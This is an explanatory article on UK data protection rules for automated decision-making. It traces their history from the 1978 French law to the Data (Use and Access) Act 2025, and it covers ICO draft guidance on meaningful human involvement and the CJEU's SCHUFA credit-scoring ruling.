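# Human oversight of automated decisions under UK data protection law

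## What is an automated decision in UK law, and where do the rules come from?

In UK data protection law, automated decision-making (ADM) means making a significant decision about a person with no meaningful human involvement. A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on the person or an effect of similar weight, such as the refusal of a benefit, a loan or a job. Human involvement is meaningful if someone has real influence on the decision before it takes effect. UK law has placed conditions on ADM since the Data Protection Act 1998, and Parliament rewrote them in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (DUAA). The current rules are Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. These "ADM provisions" replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026.

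Suppose a retailer advertises twenty warehouse jobs and receives 900 applications. Each applicant fills in a form and takes an online test. Software turns the answers into a suitability score out of 100 and emails a rejection to everyone who scores below 60. One applicant's test freezes halfway through, and she scores 41. Her rejection arrives within a minute, and nobody at the retailer has read her form or seen her score.

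Her name, answers and score are all personal data, meaning information that relates to an identifiable living person. The retailer is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and it carries the legal duties even if it rents the software from another company. Producing the score is profiling, which means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. If the form also asks about health or ethnicity, those answers are special category data, which the law protects more strictly. Data on religion and sexual orientation is also in this category. She could complain to the regulator, the ICO, formerly the Information Commissioner's Office and now the Information Commission.

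The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance dated 31 March 2026, sets out three questions for controllers: whether a system is making a decision about a person, whether the decision is significant, and whether it is solely automated, with no meaningful human involvement. If the answer to all three is yes, as it is here, the ADM provisions apply. Even a fixed cut-off in a simple program can be enough, while a generative AI tool that summarises a meeting will usually fall outside the rules. The ICO advises controllers to take the questions together, because a controller that misidentifies the decision may look for human involvement at the wrong stage. For the applicant with 41 points, the decision was the sift, and no manager took part in it, even though a manager interviews everyone on the retailer's shortlist.

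### The UK GDPR and the Data Protection Act 2018

The UK GDPR began as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in April 2016 and which applied from 25 May 2018. When the UK left the EU, section 3 of the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 kept the regulation in domestic law, and regulations made in 2019 adapted it, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in its annotated text of *Article 22*. The official UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020) has developed separately from the EU version since 11 p.m. on 31 December 2020.

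Part 2 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* supplements the UK GDPR for ordinary processing by companies and public bodies. Police forces and other law enforcement authorities come under Part 3, where section 50, as enacted, obliged a controller to notify a person in writing of a solely automated decision that the law required or authorised. A person whom police software flags in a criminal investigation therefore relies on Part 3, while the retailer's applicant relies on the UK GDPR. The intelligence services have a separate rule in section 96, which is in Part 4. The DUAA changed these parts too, as the law firm Kennedys explains in *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*.

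### Why decisions without a human get special treatment

The most practical reason is that errors can go undetected. The ICO warns that a fault such as out-of-date data can spread quickly through an automated process and affect large numbers of people. Predictions about people also always carry a margin of error. A faulty scoring rule can harm many more applicants than a recruiter who misreads one form, and the fault can continue for a long time if nobody looks at individual cases.

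*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes an early UK example, a program that a medical school built in the 1980s to sort its applications. The program was trained on admission files from earlier years, and it discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because it copied the bias of the staff who had chosen the earlier students. The case therefore gives only qualified support to human review, since a reviewer who shares the bias in the data will probably not correct it.

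A second concern is that people lose the chance to be heard. When the European Commission proposed the first EU rule in 1990, it described the rule as protecting a person's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) quotes the Commission's fear that institutions would decide solely on the basis of a person's "data shadow", the picture of that person formed from records. The applicant whose test froze could have explained her score in one sentence, but the system had no way to accept an explanation.

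Scoring also treats people as members of a statistical group. Profiling relies on correlations, and what is true of most people with a given characteristic may be false of a particular individual. This is why the ICO lists over-generalisation and stereotyping among the risks of ADM. Better statistics would reduce this problem but not remove it. Bygrave also objects on grounds of human dignity, arguing that in some circumstances the insult of being judged by a machine may itself be a significant effect.

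In 1992 the Commission also warned that a human decision-maker may give a computer's result too much weight and abdicate responsibility, because the result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character". Researchers now call this tendency automation bias. It fits poorly with a rule limited to solely automated decisions, since it arises when a person is involved in the decision. Zuiderveen Borgesius accordingly finds many of the discrimination risks similar in fully and partly automated decisions.

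### The French law of 1978 and the European directive

The rule comes from France. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, traces it to a scandal over SAFARI, a planned government database that would have linked all state records on each citizen through a single identifier. A draft law of August 1976 covered only decisions by courts and public authorities. Legislators extended the rule to private bodies during the bill's passage.

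Section 2 of the resulting Act of 6 January 1978 prohibited government and private decisions involving an appraisal of human conduct from being based solely on automated processing of a person's profile. Judges could not base such decisions on this kind of processing even in part. Section 3 added a right to know and dispute the data and logic behind a result. According to Djeffal, the parliamentary report cited "crime coefficients" in the United States and warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", but acknowledged that human decisions could be fallible too. The systems it discussed largely did not exist yet.

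A French job applicant rejected on the basis of a computer profile could therefore call the decision unlawful, and section 2 of the French law contained no exception for contracts or consent. Bygrave says that less than a handful of countries had a comparable rule before 1995, and names only Spain and Portugal besides France.

The European Commission took up the idea for a different reason. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) explains that by 1990 the Commission feared diverging national data protection laws would hinder the EU's internal market. Its 1990 proposal included a right, without exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on an automated profile. The European Parliament wanted exceptions, including one for consent. The Commission refused the consent exception, and the negotiators settled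 on two exceptions, for contracts and for decisions authorised by law.

The right in Article 15 of the Data Protection Directive, adopted in October 1995, applied only if four conditions were met: there was a decision, it had legal or significant effects, it was based solely on automated processing, and the processing was meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness or performance at work. Bygrave compared the right to a house of cards because it no longer applied if any one condition failed.

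The rule's weakest point was the word "solely". Read literally, it would let any controller escape the rule by having an employee sign off the computer's result. Bygrave argued for a looser reading, under which a decision is still solely automated if a person formally takes it but nobody actively assesses the output first. The Commission's 1992 commentary supports him. The Commission wrote that data processing could aid a decision, but that "human judgement must have its place". It gave the example of an employer who rejects a job-seeker solely on the result of a computerised psychological test. The present test of meaningful human involvement comes from this reading.

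### Section 12 of the Data Protection Act 1998

Directives take effect through national law, and the UK implemented Article 15 in section 12 of the *Data Protection Act 1998*. Section 12 gave people a right to object to solely automated decisions but did not prohibit them. A person could send a controller written notice at any time requiring it to take no significant decision about her solely by automated means. If she had sent no notice and the controller took such a decision, it had to tell her as soon as reasonably practicable. She then had 21 days to demand that it reconsider or make a new decision by other means, and the controller had 21 days to reply with the steps it intended to take. If it failed to comply with a notice or demand, a court could order it to reconsider or to make a new decision that was not solely automated.

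Under section 12, someone like the warehouse applicant would at least have learned that no person had made the decision, unless the decision was exempt. Hiring decisions fitted the exemption well. It covered decisions that the controller took under an enactment or while considering whether to enter into a contract with the person, provided that the controller either granted the person's request or had taken steps to safeguard their interests. The Act's example of such a step was letting the person make representations. An employer that let applicants do this did not have to tell a rejected applicant that the decision was automated, or reconsider it.

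### Article 22 and section 14

When the EU replaced the Directive with the GDPR, it changed the rule on automated decisions again. In 2014 the European Parliament voted for a text that would have covered significant decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, and would have required a human assessment with an explanation. Djeffal records that "predominantly" was dropped in negotiations with the member states. If it had stayed, much of the later argument about token reviewers would have mattered less.

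Article 22, headed *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gave people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The right did not apply if the decision was necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorised it, or if the person had given explicit consent, an exception the Commission had refused to accept in 1992. In contract and consent cases, the controller had to offer at least human intervention (review by a person, at the request of the individual affected), a chance for the individual to express their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. Decisions based on special category data faced further limits.

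Lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22 banned such decisions outright or only gave people a right they could invoke. Djeffal points out that this mattered because controllers face less risk under a rule that operates only when someone complains. In the UK, the ICO took the stricter view. Its pre-reform guidance, *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, said that organisations could "only" decide in this way on one of the three grounds. *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, a book chapter comparing the two texts, concludes, though with doubts, that Article 22 was on its face stronger than Article 15.

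The warehouse applicant's position improved on 25 May 2018, when the 2018 Act repealed section 12 of the 1998 Act. Before letting software reject her, the retailer would now have had to show that automated sifting was necessary for entering into a contract or that she had explicitly consented. In either case, she could ask for a person to review the decision.

Section 14 of the 2018 Act covered decisions that the law required or authorised, such as many decisions on benefits. It supplied the safeguards that Article 22 left to national law, as shown in the text published by Better Regulation. The controller had to notify the person in writing that the decision was solely automated. The person then had one month to ask the controller to reconsider it or to take a new decision that was not solely automated. Section 12 of the 1998 Act had imposed a duty to notify after each decision more generally,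 but in ordinary processing the 2018 Act kept that duty only for this group.

### From the 2021 proposal to the 2025 Act

After leaving the EU, the UK was free to change Article 22. In September 2021 the government's consultation paper, *Data: A New Direction*, invited views on a taskforce's recommendation to remove it. Solely automated decisions would then have needed only the legal basis required for any use of personal data, and a rejected applicant would have lost the specific right to human intervention. That December, *Legal developments show data privacy trust critical for tech companies* (HSF Kramer, 2021) raised the prospect of divergence from Europe and argued that AI would deliver its benefits only if people trusted its outputs and kept supplying their data. Most respondents opposed removal, and in June 2022 the government decided to rewrite the article instead.

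Rewriting Article 22 took three bills. The government introduced the first, the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, in July 2022 and withdrew it in March 2023 in favour of a second version, which fell when Parliament closed for the 2024 general election. Both versions contained new Articles 22A to 22D, but neither became law, so Article 22 still applied to automated decisions made in those years.

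The next government reintroduced similar articles in the bill that became the DUAA, which received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025, according to the ICO's *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement*. Section 80 replaces Article 22 with the new articles. The notes to the official text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) show that the section at first had effect only so that ministers could make regulations, so an applicant rejected by software in the autumn of 2025 could still rely on the old rule. If the rejection came on or after 5 February 2026, the employer no longer needs one of the three grounds unless special category data play a part in the decision, but it must still provide safeguards, including human intervention if the applicant asks for it.

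## What does the law require since February 2026?

UK data protection law does not require a human decision-maker for most decisions. An employer or lender that uses software for a significant decision can involve a person meaningfully, in which case the provisions on automated decision-making do not apply. Otherwise, it must provide the safeguards in Article 22C: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the outcome. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses special category data.

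Article 22 previously gave people a right not to be subject to such decisions (Fieldfisher, *Article 22 GDPR*). Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* contains no such right for ordinary decisions. It defines the main terms, restricts automated decision-making in two situations and otherwise requires the controller to have safeguards in place. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a change from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The ICO calls the new position "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*), and a person will usually make that challenge after the software has decided.

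Much of the detail comes from the ICO's draft guidance, which does not have the force of the statute. The ICO (2026) consulted on the draft from 31 March to 29 May 2026. The ICO's *Technology* lists the final version for "Winter 2026", and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November 2026, still describes the ICO's work on automated decision-making as forthcoming. The ICO could change its examples before it publishes the final version, and a court could interpret the articles differently than the ICO does.

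### Is there a decision?

The UK GDPR does not define "decision". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of the draft, interprets the word broadly as any conclusion that follows consideration or analysis and that may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights. However, the system must evaluate personal information. If a business decides in advance which payment cards it accepts, and its website rejects the others, the ICO considers that the business made the decision and the website only applied it. But if a lettings platform's software analyses applicants' letting history, landlord ratings, payments and behaviour to judge who may rent an expensive property, the software makes the decision.

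The rejected warehouse applicant is in the same position as the would-be tenant. A manager chose the pass mark of 60, but software evaluated the applicant's answers and gave her 41. The position is less clear if the retailer's form automatically rejects anyone who ticks "no" when asked about a forklift licence. On the ICO's reading, the retailer arguably made that decision when it wrote the rule, so an applicant who ticked "no" by mistake would have no right to human intervention under Article 22C.

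Article 22A does not expressly support an exception for fixed rules. The article's only test is whether a human was involved in "the taking of the decision". Requiring the software to evaluate the person is closer to the 1995 Directive, which covered only processing meant to evaluate personal aspects. The exception is also hard to reconcile with the ICO's view that designing a system is not meaningful human involvement, because designers do their work long before anyone applies. People who write fixed rules also do their work long before anyone applies.

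The ICO's examples add to the difficulty because they include penalties and tax liabilities, which software can often calculate from fixed rules. In another chapter of the draft, the ICO accepts that a fixed cut-off in a simple program may be enough for ADM. The exception makes sense for payment cards, where nothing about the customer affects the result. A controller that relied on it for job rejections or fines would be taking a legal risk.

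### Is the decision significant?

A legal effect is the easier to identify of the two effects that make a decision significant. It is a change to someone's legal status or rights. The ICO's examples are approving or refusing a benefit, visa or permit, deciding how much tax is due, and issuing a fine.

Whether an effect is "similarly significant" is a question of degree. The ICO looks for an equivalent impact on a person's circumstances, behaviour, opportunities or choices. Automatic refusal of online credit qualifies, as does recruitment by software without meaningful human involvement. Freezing a bank account over suspected fraud can also qualify. A video service's recommendation usually does not, even though software alone selects it.

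Controllers that are unsure should consider the effect on matters such as the person's finances, work, health, education, housing and reputation. The ICO also includes effects on behaviour, which extends the rules beyond decisions about who gets a loan or a job. One example is an online game that profiles children and offers them personalised advantages to keep them playing. The ICO considers this manipulation likely to be significant. It also lists dynamic pricing and discriminatory offers. The draft sets no threshold for how strong the influence must be, so a controller that personalises prices or offers cannot easily tell when the rules apply.

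The same decision can affect some people much more than others. A cut in a credit limit may be trivial for a customer with savings but serious for one who relies on the card to buy food. The ICO advises controllers to provide the safeguards for everyone unless they are confident that they can separate the two groups accurately.

A significant effect need not be harmful. Parliament included the word "adverse" in the parallel rules for the police but left it out of Article 22A. The government's explanatory notes to the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* (2025) explain that this is because effects under the UK GDPR "may be more nuanced". A loan approval can therefore be ADM, just as a refusal can, and a borrower who gets the loan on poor terms could still contest the decision.

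### Is the decision solely automated?

Under Article 22A, a decision counts as solely automated if nobody was meaningfully involved in taking it, but Parliament did not define "meaningful". Article 22A(2) requires only that anyone assessing the involvement consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. It does not state what follows if the decision was reached almost entirely that way. The ICO treats heavy reliance on profiling as a reason for caution, because a reviewer may struggle to explain or challenge a complex profile.

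The ICO also expects the person to have authority to change the outcome and to be involved before the controller applies it. The draft describes a bank whose software decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit. Staff look at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO regards this as a decision without meaningful human involvement.

### Involving a person or providing safeguards

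The ADM provisions do not prioritise human involvement over automation with safeguards, but the choice affects the individual's rights. A job applicant can use Article 22C to demand a review if software rejects her without meaningful human involvement, but not if a recruiter with real influence over the decision rejects her, however carelessly. Human involvement may protect her before the decision, but it removes her Article 22C rights afterwards. A controller that wants to avoid providing safeguards therefore has a reason to overstate how much its staff contribute to decisions.

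A controller can also divide its decisions between the two arrangements. A lender might let software approve straightforward applications and send every likely refusal to an underwriter who can approve the loan. The refusals would fall outside the ADM provisions if the underwriter's involvement was meaningful. The automatic approvals would still be ADM if they had a significant effect, so the lender would need safeguards for those customers.

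The rest of data protection law still applies in both arrangements. The law firm Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making* quotes the government's description of the reform as a "more permissive framework", but takes the length of the ICO's draft as a sign of how many requirements remain.

### Which lawful bases can support automated decisions?

Any use of personal data needs a lawful basis under Article 6 of the UK GDPR, such as consent, a contract or a public task. Before February 2026, a controller using ADM also had to meet one of the three grounds in Article 22. The explanatory notes confirm that the DUAA removed this requirement for decisions that do not use special category data, so an Article 6 basis is now enough for those decisions, with one exception.

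The most important newly available basis is legitimate interests. It allows a controller to use personal data for its own purpose, such as filling a vacancy efficiently, if the processing is necessary for that purpose and the individual's interests and rights do not outweigh it. An employer can now use this basis to justify ADM, which Article 22 did not allow, if it weighs the effect on applicants. However, the employer makes that assessment itself, and an applicant may never see it.

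The change for public bodies is smaller, because they cannot rely on legitimate interests when they perform their public tasks. They can rely on the public task basis, which the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) covers, if the task is their own and has a basis in law. Article 22C now sets the safeguards for all ADM under the UK GDPR, including decisions that the law authorises.

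Consent has also become slightly easier to use. Article 22 required explicit consent for an automated decision based on ordinary data, whereas the general standard now applies. Consent must still be informed and freely given, which is often difficult when a person needs the job or the loan.

### The restrictions in Article 22B

The more important of Article 22B's two restrictions concerns special category data. A controller may not take a significant decision solely by automated means if the decision is based "entirely or partly" on such data, unless it meets one of two conditions. Because of the word "partly", if a recruitment tool scores an applicant on twenty answers and only one is about a disability, the restriction still covers the whole decision.

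One way to satisfy Article 22B is to base the decision entirely on processing of personal data to which the person has explicitly consented. Read literally, this requires explicit consent for all the personal data behind the decision, including data that is not sensitive. An insurer would not meet the condition if it obtained consent to use a customer's medical answers but then added information from a credit reference agency without explicit consent.

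Under the alternative, either the decision must be necessary for a contract between the person and a controller, or the law must require or authorise it. The processing must also be necessary for reasons of substantial public interest under Article 9(2)(g). Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act 2018 sets out the recognised reasons. A company cannot meet both requirements merely by showing that it needs an automated decision to offer a contract.

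If neither condition is met, the controller must either involve a person meaningfully in the decision or leave the special category data out of it. This is the main situation in which the law still effectively requires a human decision-maker.

The other restriction concerns recognised legitimate interests, a lawful basis that the DUAA created. This basis covers purposes that Parliament approved in advance and listed in Annex 1 to the UK GDPR, including the prevention of crime. A controller that relies on it does not have to weigh its purpose against the effect on the individual. Article 22B(4) prohibits ADM if the decision-maker's processing for the decision relies on this basis, even in part.

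For example, a bank whose software automatically freezes accounts on suspicion of fraud cannot rely on the crime prevention purpose in Annex 1 for the freeze. It would need another basis, such as ordinary legitimate interests, and would then have to consider the effect on customers. The restriction prevents controllers from using a lawful basis that requires no balancing of interests for a decision that no person has considered.

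### What can ministers change?

Article 22D allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that change how these rules work. The regulations can specify cases in which there is, or is not, meaningful human involvement, and decisions that do, or do not, have a similarly significant effect. The explanatory notes justify the first power by citing new technologies and the second by citing changing social expectations.

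Both powers can narrow the rules as well as widen them. A minister could provide that a brief check by a trained employee counts as meaningful involvement in a type of case, and those decisions would fall outside the ADM provisions. Another regulation could remove a type of decision from the "similarly significant" category. Ministers have no such power over decisions that produce a legal effect, so they could not use Article 22D to declare the refusal of a statutory benefit insignificant.

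Ministers' power over safeguards is more limited. Regulations can require additional measures, set out how and when controllers must provide the existing ones, or specify that a particular measure is inadequate, but they cannot amend Article 22C. On its wording, this power lets ministers add to the four safeguards but not abolish any of them. Ministers could more easily reduce the number of decisions that need safeguards than weaken the safeguards themselves.

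Both Houses of Parliament must approve any regulations made under Article 22D, under the affirmative procedure. Ministers do not appear to have made any so far. Separate regulations on AI and automated decisions came into force on 12 May 2026. They require the Information Commission to prepare a code of practice, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO intends its ADM guidance to inform that code.

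The May regulations do not define meaningful involvement under Article 22D. UK Parliament's *Enabling legislation* lists the Data Protection Act 2018 as the only Act under which ministers made them. According to UK Parliament's *Code of Practice on Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making Regulations 2026* (2026), they also followed the negative procedure, so they could become law without a vote.

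### The old and new rules compared

| | Article 22, before 5 February 2026 | Articles 22A to 22D, from 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A right not to be subject to ADM, with exceptions | ADM allowed with safeguards, subject to two restrictions |
| Meaning of "solely automated" | No definition in the article | No meaningful human involvement, taking account of profiling |
| Effect on the person | Legal or similarly significant | Legal or similarly significant |
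| Ordinary personal data | Necessity for a contract, authorisation by law, or explicit consent | Any lawful basis except recognised legitimate interests |
| Special category data | One of the same three grounds, plus explicit consent or substantial public interest | Explicit consent to all the processing, or necessity for a contract or legal authority plus substantial public interest |
| Safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to express a view and a way to contest, in contract and consent cases; separate rules for decisions authorised by law | The four safeguards in Article 22C for all ADM |
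| Ministers' power to define the terms | None in Article 22 | Power to define meaningful involvement and similarly significant effects |

A man applies for a loan online, and software refuses him within seconds based on his income and credit history. The software has evaluated him, no employee was involved, and the ICO treats automatic credit refusals as significant. Under Article 22, the lender would probably have argued that it needed an automated decision to enter into a contract. That argument was open to dispute, since lenders can also use underwriters. If it failed, the lender needed his explicit consent.

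The lender can now rely on legitimate interests without proving that automation is necessary for the contract. The applicant can ask for human intervention under either set of rules, so the practical difference for him is modest. The difference would be greater if the software also analysed his bank transactions and used payments that revealed his religion or a health condition, because Article 22B would then restrict the decision.

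An employer's software ranks 900 CVs and rejects the bottom 700 without anyone reading them. This employer would have had more difficulty than the lender under Article 22. People can read CVs, so it was hard to claim that an automated rejection was necessary for an employment contract. Explicit consent was also doubtful, because applicants may have felt they had no real choice.

Under the new rules the employer can rely on legitimate interests if it has weighed the effect on applicants and offers the four safeguards. So a practice that was hard to justify in January 2026 may have been lawful a few weeks later. If a recruiter instead considers each CV and can change the ranking before any rejection goes out, the ADM provisions do not apply, so they give applicants no right to human intervention. If the software takes account of a disability that an applicant mentions, the employer must meet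 one of the conditions for special category data.

A woman applies for life insurance, and software declines her application based on her answers about her medical history. Before February 2026, Article 22 required the insurer to have one of the three general grounds, such as necessity for a contract, and also explicit consent or a substantial public interest. The requirements are now much the same. The insurer can obtain her explicit consent to all the processing behind the decision, or show that the automated decision is necessary for the contract and that a substantial public interest condition applies. Schedule 1 to the 2018 Act includes a condition for insurance, but the insurer must meet its terms.

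If the insurer relies on consent, it should offer people who refuse an alternative, such as applying to a human underwriter, because consent is unlikely to be freely given if the only other option is no insurance. A car insurer that uses only the applicant's age, address and driving record does not face these conditions, although its decision may be just as important to the applicant. The reform therefore makes the type of data more important than it was under Article 22, when both insurers had to justify automating the decision.

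### Decisions taken before 5 February 2026

The government's commencement plan, in *Data Use and Access Act 2025*, was for the DUAA's main data protection changes to take effect about six months after Royal Assent. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026) reports that the date then slipped from 19 December 2025. A minister signed the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026) on 29 January 2026, so controllers had one week before the new rules began.

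The date of the decision determines which rules apply. Regulation 5 preserves the old safeguards for earlier decisions, so if a lender's software refused an application on 4 February, the old rules govern the refusal even if the applicant complained in March. If she applied on 4 February and the software refused her on 6 February, the new rules apply.

Regulation 5 may leave a gap because it refers only to decisions to which the old safeguards applied. It does not obviously cover an employer that used software to reject applicants in 2025 with neither a contractual need nor consent. The explanatory note to the regulations states more broadly that the changes apply only to decisions taken on or after commencement, and Erskine-Fox also writes that the provisions are not retroactive. The broader reading is more convincing, because otherwise an employer could escape Article 22 by meeting none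 of its conditions.

Some controllers will have used the same software before and after the change. Mondaq's *ICO issues guidance on the Data (Use and Access) Act* quotes the ICO as saying that it will decide whether to act under an old provision or, if the breach is continuing, consider the new one. When it considers action under the new provisions, the ICO will take account of the guidance available at the time of the alleged breach. An employer that used software to reject applicants in January and again in March 2026, without offering human intervention either time, could therefore face action under the new rules for the March rejections, even though the ICO had not yet finalised its guidance.

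## When does a person's part in a decision count as meaningful?

A person's part in a decision counts as meaningful if they consider the individual case before the decision takes effect and can actually change the result. This is the core of the ICO's draft guidance. The statute is much shorter, and neither text settles the hardest cases, in which software produces a score and someone acts on it later. When such cases have reached European courts, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision in itself, while a Dutch appeal court looked for evidence that Uber's staff had done more than confirm what the software had flagged.

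### The statutory test

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* does not define "meaningful", but Article 22A refers to human involvement "in the taking of the decision", which excludes anyone who first opens the file after the decision is made. The Act also requires a lender classifying its own system to consider how far its decisions rest on profiling, and the same duty applies to a judge who later checks the lender's answer.

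The same section of the Act contains a looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". If an officer could have stopped a decision but never looked at it, the decision would probably not count as entirely automated. Article 22A requires involvement, so an unused opportunity should not be enough for an employer or a bank. Parliament wrote both tests at the same time, which makes it harder to argue that they mean the same thing.

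The Act also uses "meaningful human involvement" to describe reviews that take place after a decision. In some cases, for example to avoid prejudicing a criminal investigation, a police force may withhold the usual safeguards if it soon reconsiders the decision with meaningful human involvement. Such a review can be meaningful, but it does not change how the original decision was taken. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's local government innovation office, LOTI, and the law firm Shoosmiths, distinguishes between human review that determines whether a decision is solely automated and human review that data protection law requires the controller to carry out.

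The idea that token involvement does not count is older than the Act. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of European data protection regulators, adopted guidelines on the old Article 22 in October 2017 and revised them in February 2018. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) summarises the guidelines as requiring human involvement to be more than symbolic and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The ICO took a similar position. According to *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (Data Protection Report, 2019), UK and European guidance advised that reviewers should check a system's recommendation and not "routinely" apply it.

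The ICO's current draft builds on this guidance. The planned statutory code of practice will carry more weight, because courts must take it into account where relevant. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026) predicts that the code will not take effect before 2027.

### The ICO's five criteria

The ICO's draft guidance lists five things that a person should do or have for their involvement to be meaningful. The list is not exhaustive, but its wording suggests that a reviewer needs all five. The draft uses "should" for the list and the stronger "must" for two related points. The person must act before the controller applies the decision, and the controller must consider its reliance on profiling.

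**The review must happen before the decision takes effect.** In the ICO's credit-limit example, the bank's staff look at a case only after the customer has challenged the result. Even if they review it carefully and reverse the software's decision, the original decision had no meaningful human involvement. The same is true when an employer audits its automated rejections every month, because it has already sent them to the applicants.

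**Ability to influence the outcome.** A person can look at a case in time and still have no effect on it. If a recruiter can read every application but the system sends its rejections at midnight whether or not she has finished, she has no real influence over the applications she did not reach. A recruiter who sees only the shortlist also fails this criterion, because she cannot help the applicants whom the software has already removed. Employers may often overlook this. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* quotes the ICO's finding that many employers using automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions.

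The draft does not explain how discretion and authority to alter the decision differ from influence. Influence probably concerns what the reviewer can do in practice, while authority concerns what the organisation allows. A call-centre worker who may only read out the computer's answer lacks authority, as does a junior underwriter whose instructions forbid approving anyone below a given score. The case is less clear if the underwriter may depart from the score only with a supervisor's approval. If supervisors consider such requests properly, the underwriter and supervisor together probably have the necessary authority. If supervisors refuse every request, the underwriter has no discretion in practice.

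**Training and qualifications.** The reviewer needs to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. A senior manager with full authority does not qualify if they don't know what a suitability score of 41 measures, or that a frozen test can produce one. Organisations that buy scores from another company may be unable to train their staff to understand them if the supplier keeps its method secret.

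**Attention to the relevant data.** The reviewer should take account of the data and factors on which the decision was based. A person who sees only a score, or a red or green light, does not meet this criterion. However, the draft does not expressly require the reviewer to look beyond the information the software used. When the warehouse applicant's test froze, the software based its decision on her answers, and a reviewer who looked only at those answers might not notice the fault. The reviewer would need another source of information, such as a technical log or a call to the applicant.

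The ICO's example of meaningful involvement is a warning for lateness. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and the HR manager reviews the data and then decides to issue a warning. The example helpfully shows that the manager can take the decision even if all the evidence came from the automated system. But it omits most of the difficult facts, including how long the manager spent on the case, whether she asked the employee for an explanation, and whether she had ever decided against a warning after a flag. An HR manager who signs a pile of warnings without reading the records would fail several of the criteria.

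### Why the test applies to every decision

The ICO expects the person involved to apply the criteria each time they make a decision about someone. This follows from the statute, which refers to involvement in the taking of "the decision", meaning the one that affects that individual. If someone carefully reviews one applicant's file but nobody opens the next applicant's, the second decision has had no meaningful human involvement.

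For this reason the ICO does not accept occasional spot checks as meaningful involvement. If a manager examines every tenth refusal before it goes out, the other nine still have no human involvement. Spot checks can reveal a fault in the software, but they cannot take the unchecked decisions outside the rules.

Designing an automated system does not count as meaningful involvement in its decisions, because the developer makes her choices too early to respond to a particular person's circumstances. She may still have more influence over the results than any reviewer, because her choices affect every case.

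The ICO treats a decision as automated if a person only enters the data and the software does the rest. A clerk who types a benefit claimant's details into a system has dealt with that claimant's file and could affect the result by making a mistake, but the clerk exercises no judgement about whether the claimant should receive the benefit.

The ICO also advises controllers to record how the person was involved. In practice this record may matter as much as the criteria, because without it an outsider usually cannot tell a careful review from a quick click. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the draft guidance, mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

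### When the score comes first: the SCHUFA ruling

To apply the criteria, the controller must know which decision to examine. That decision is often hard to identify when software produces a score and a person then acts on it. The person took part in the decision if it is the final step, but may have become involved too late if the score had in effect already determined the result.

The leading European case concerns SCHUFA, a German credit information agency that sells scores to lenders. A score estimates how likely a person is to repay, and SCHUFA calculates it by comparing the person with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held about her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms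 but, citing trade secrecy, withheld the factors and their weighting. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. The CJEU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* on 7 December 2023 that it was, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

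The court examined three conditions in Article 22 of the EU GDPR. It held that the word "decision" was broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. It accepted that the calculation was automated, since everyone agreed that it was profiling. On whether the effect was significant, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Because the score played a determining role, producing it was itself a decision with a significant effect.

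The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how it had reached the score. The bank might have to explain its decision, but it generally would not have the information to do so. Companies could then avoid the rule by dividing the work between them. The judgment closes this gap by placing the duty on the company that knows how the score works.

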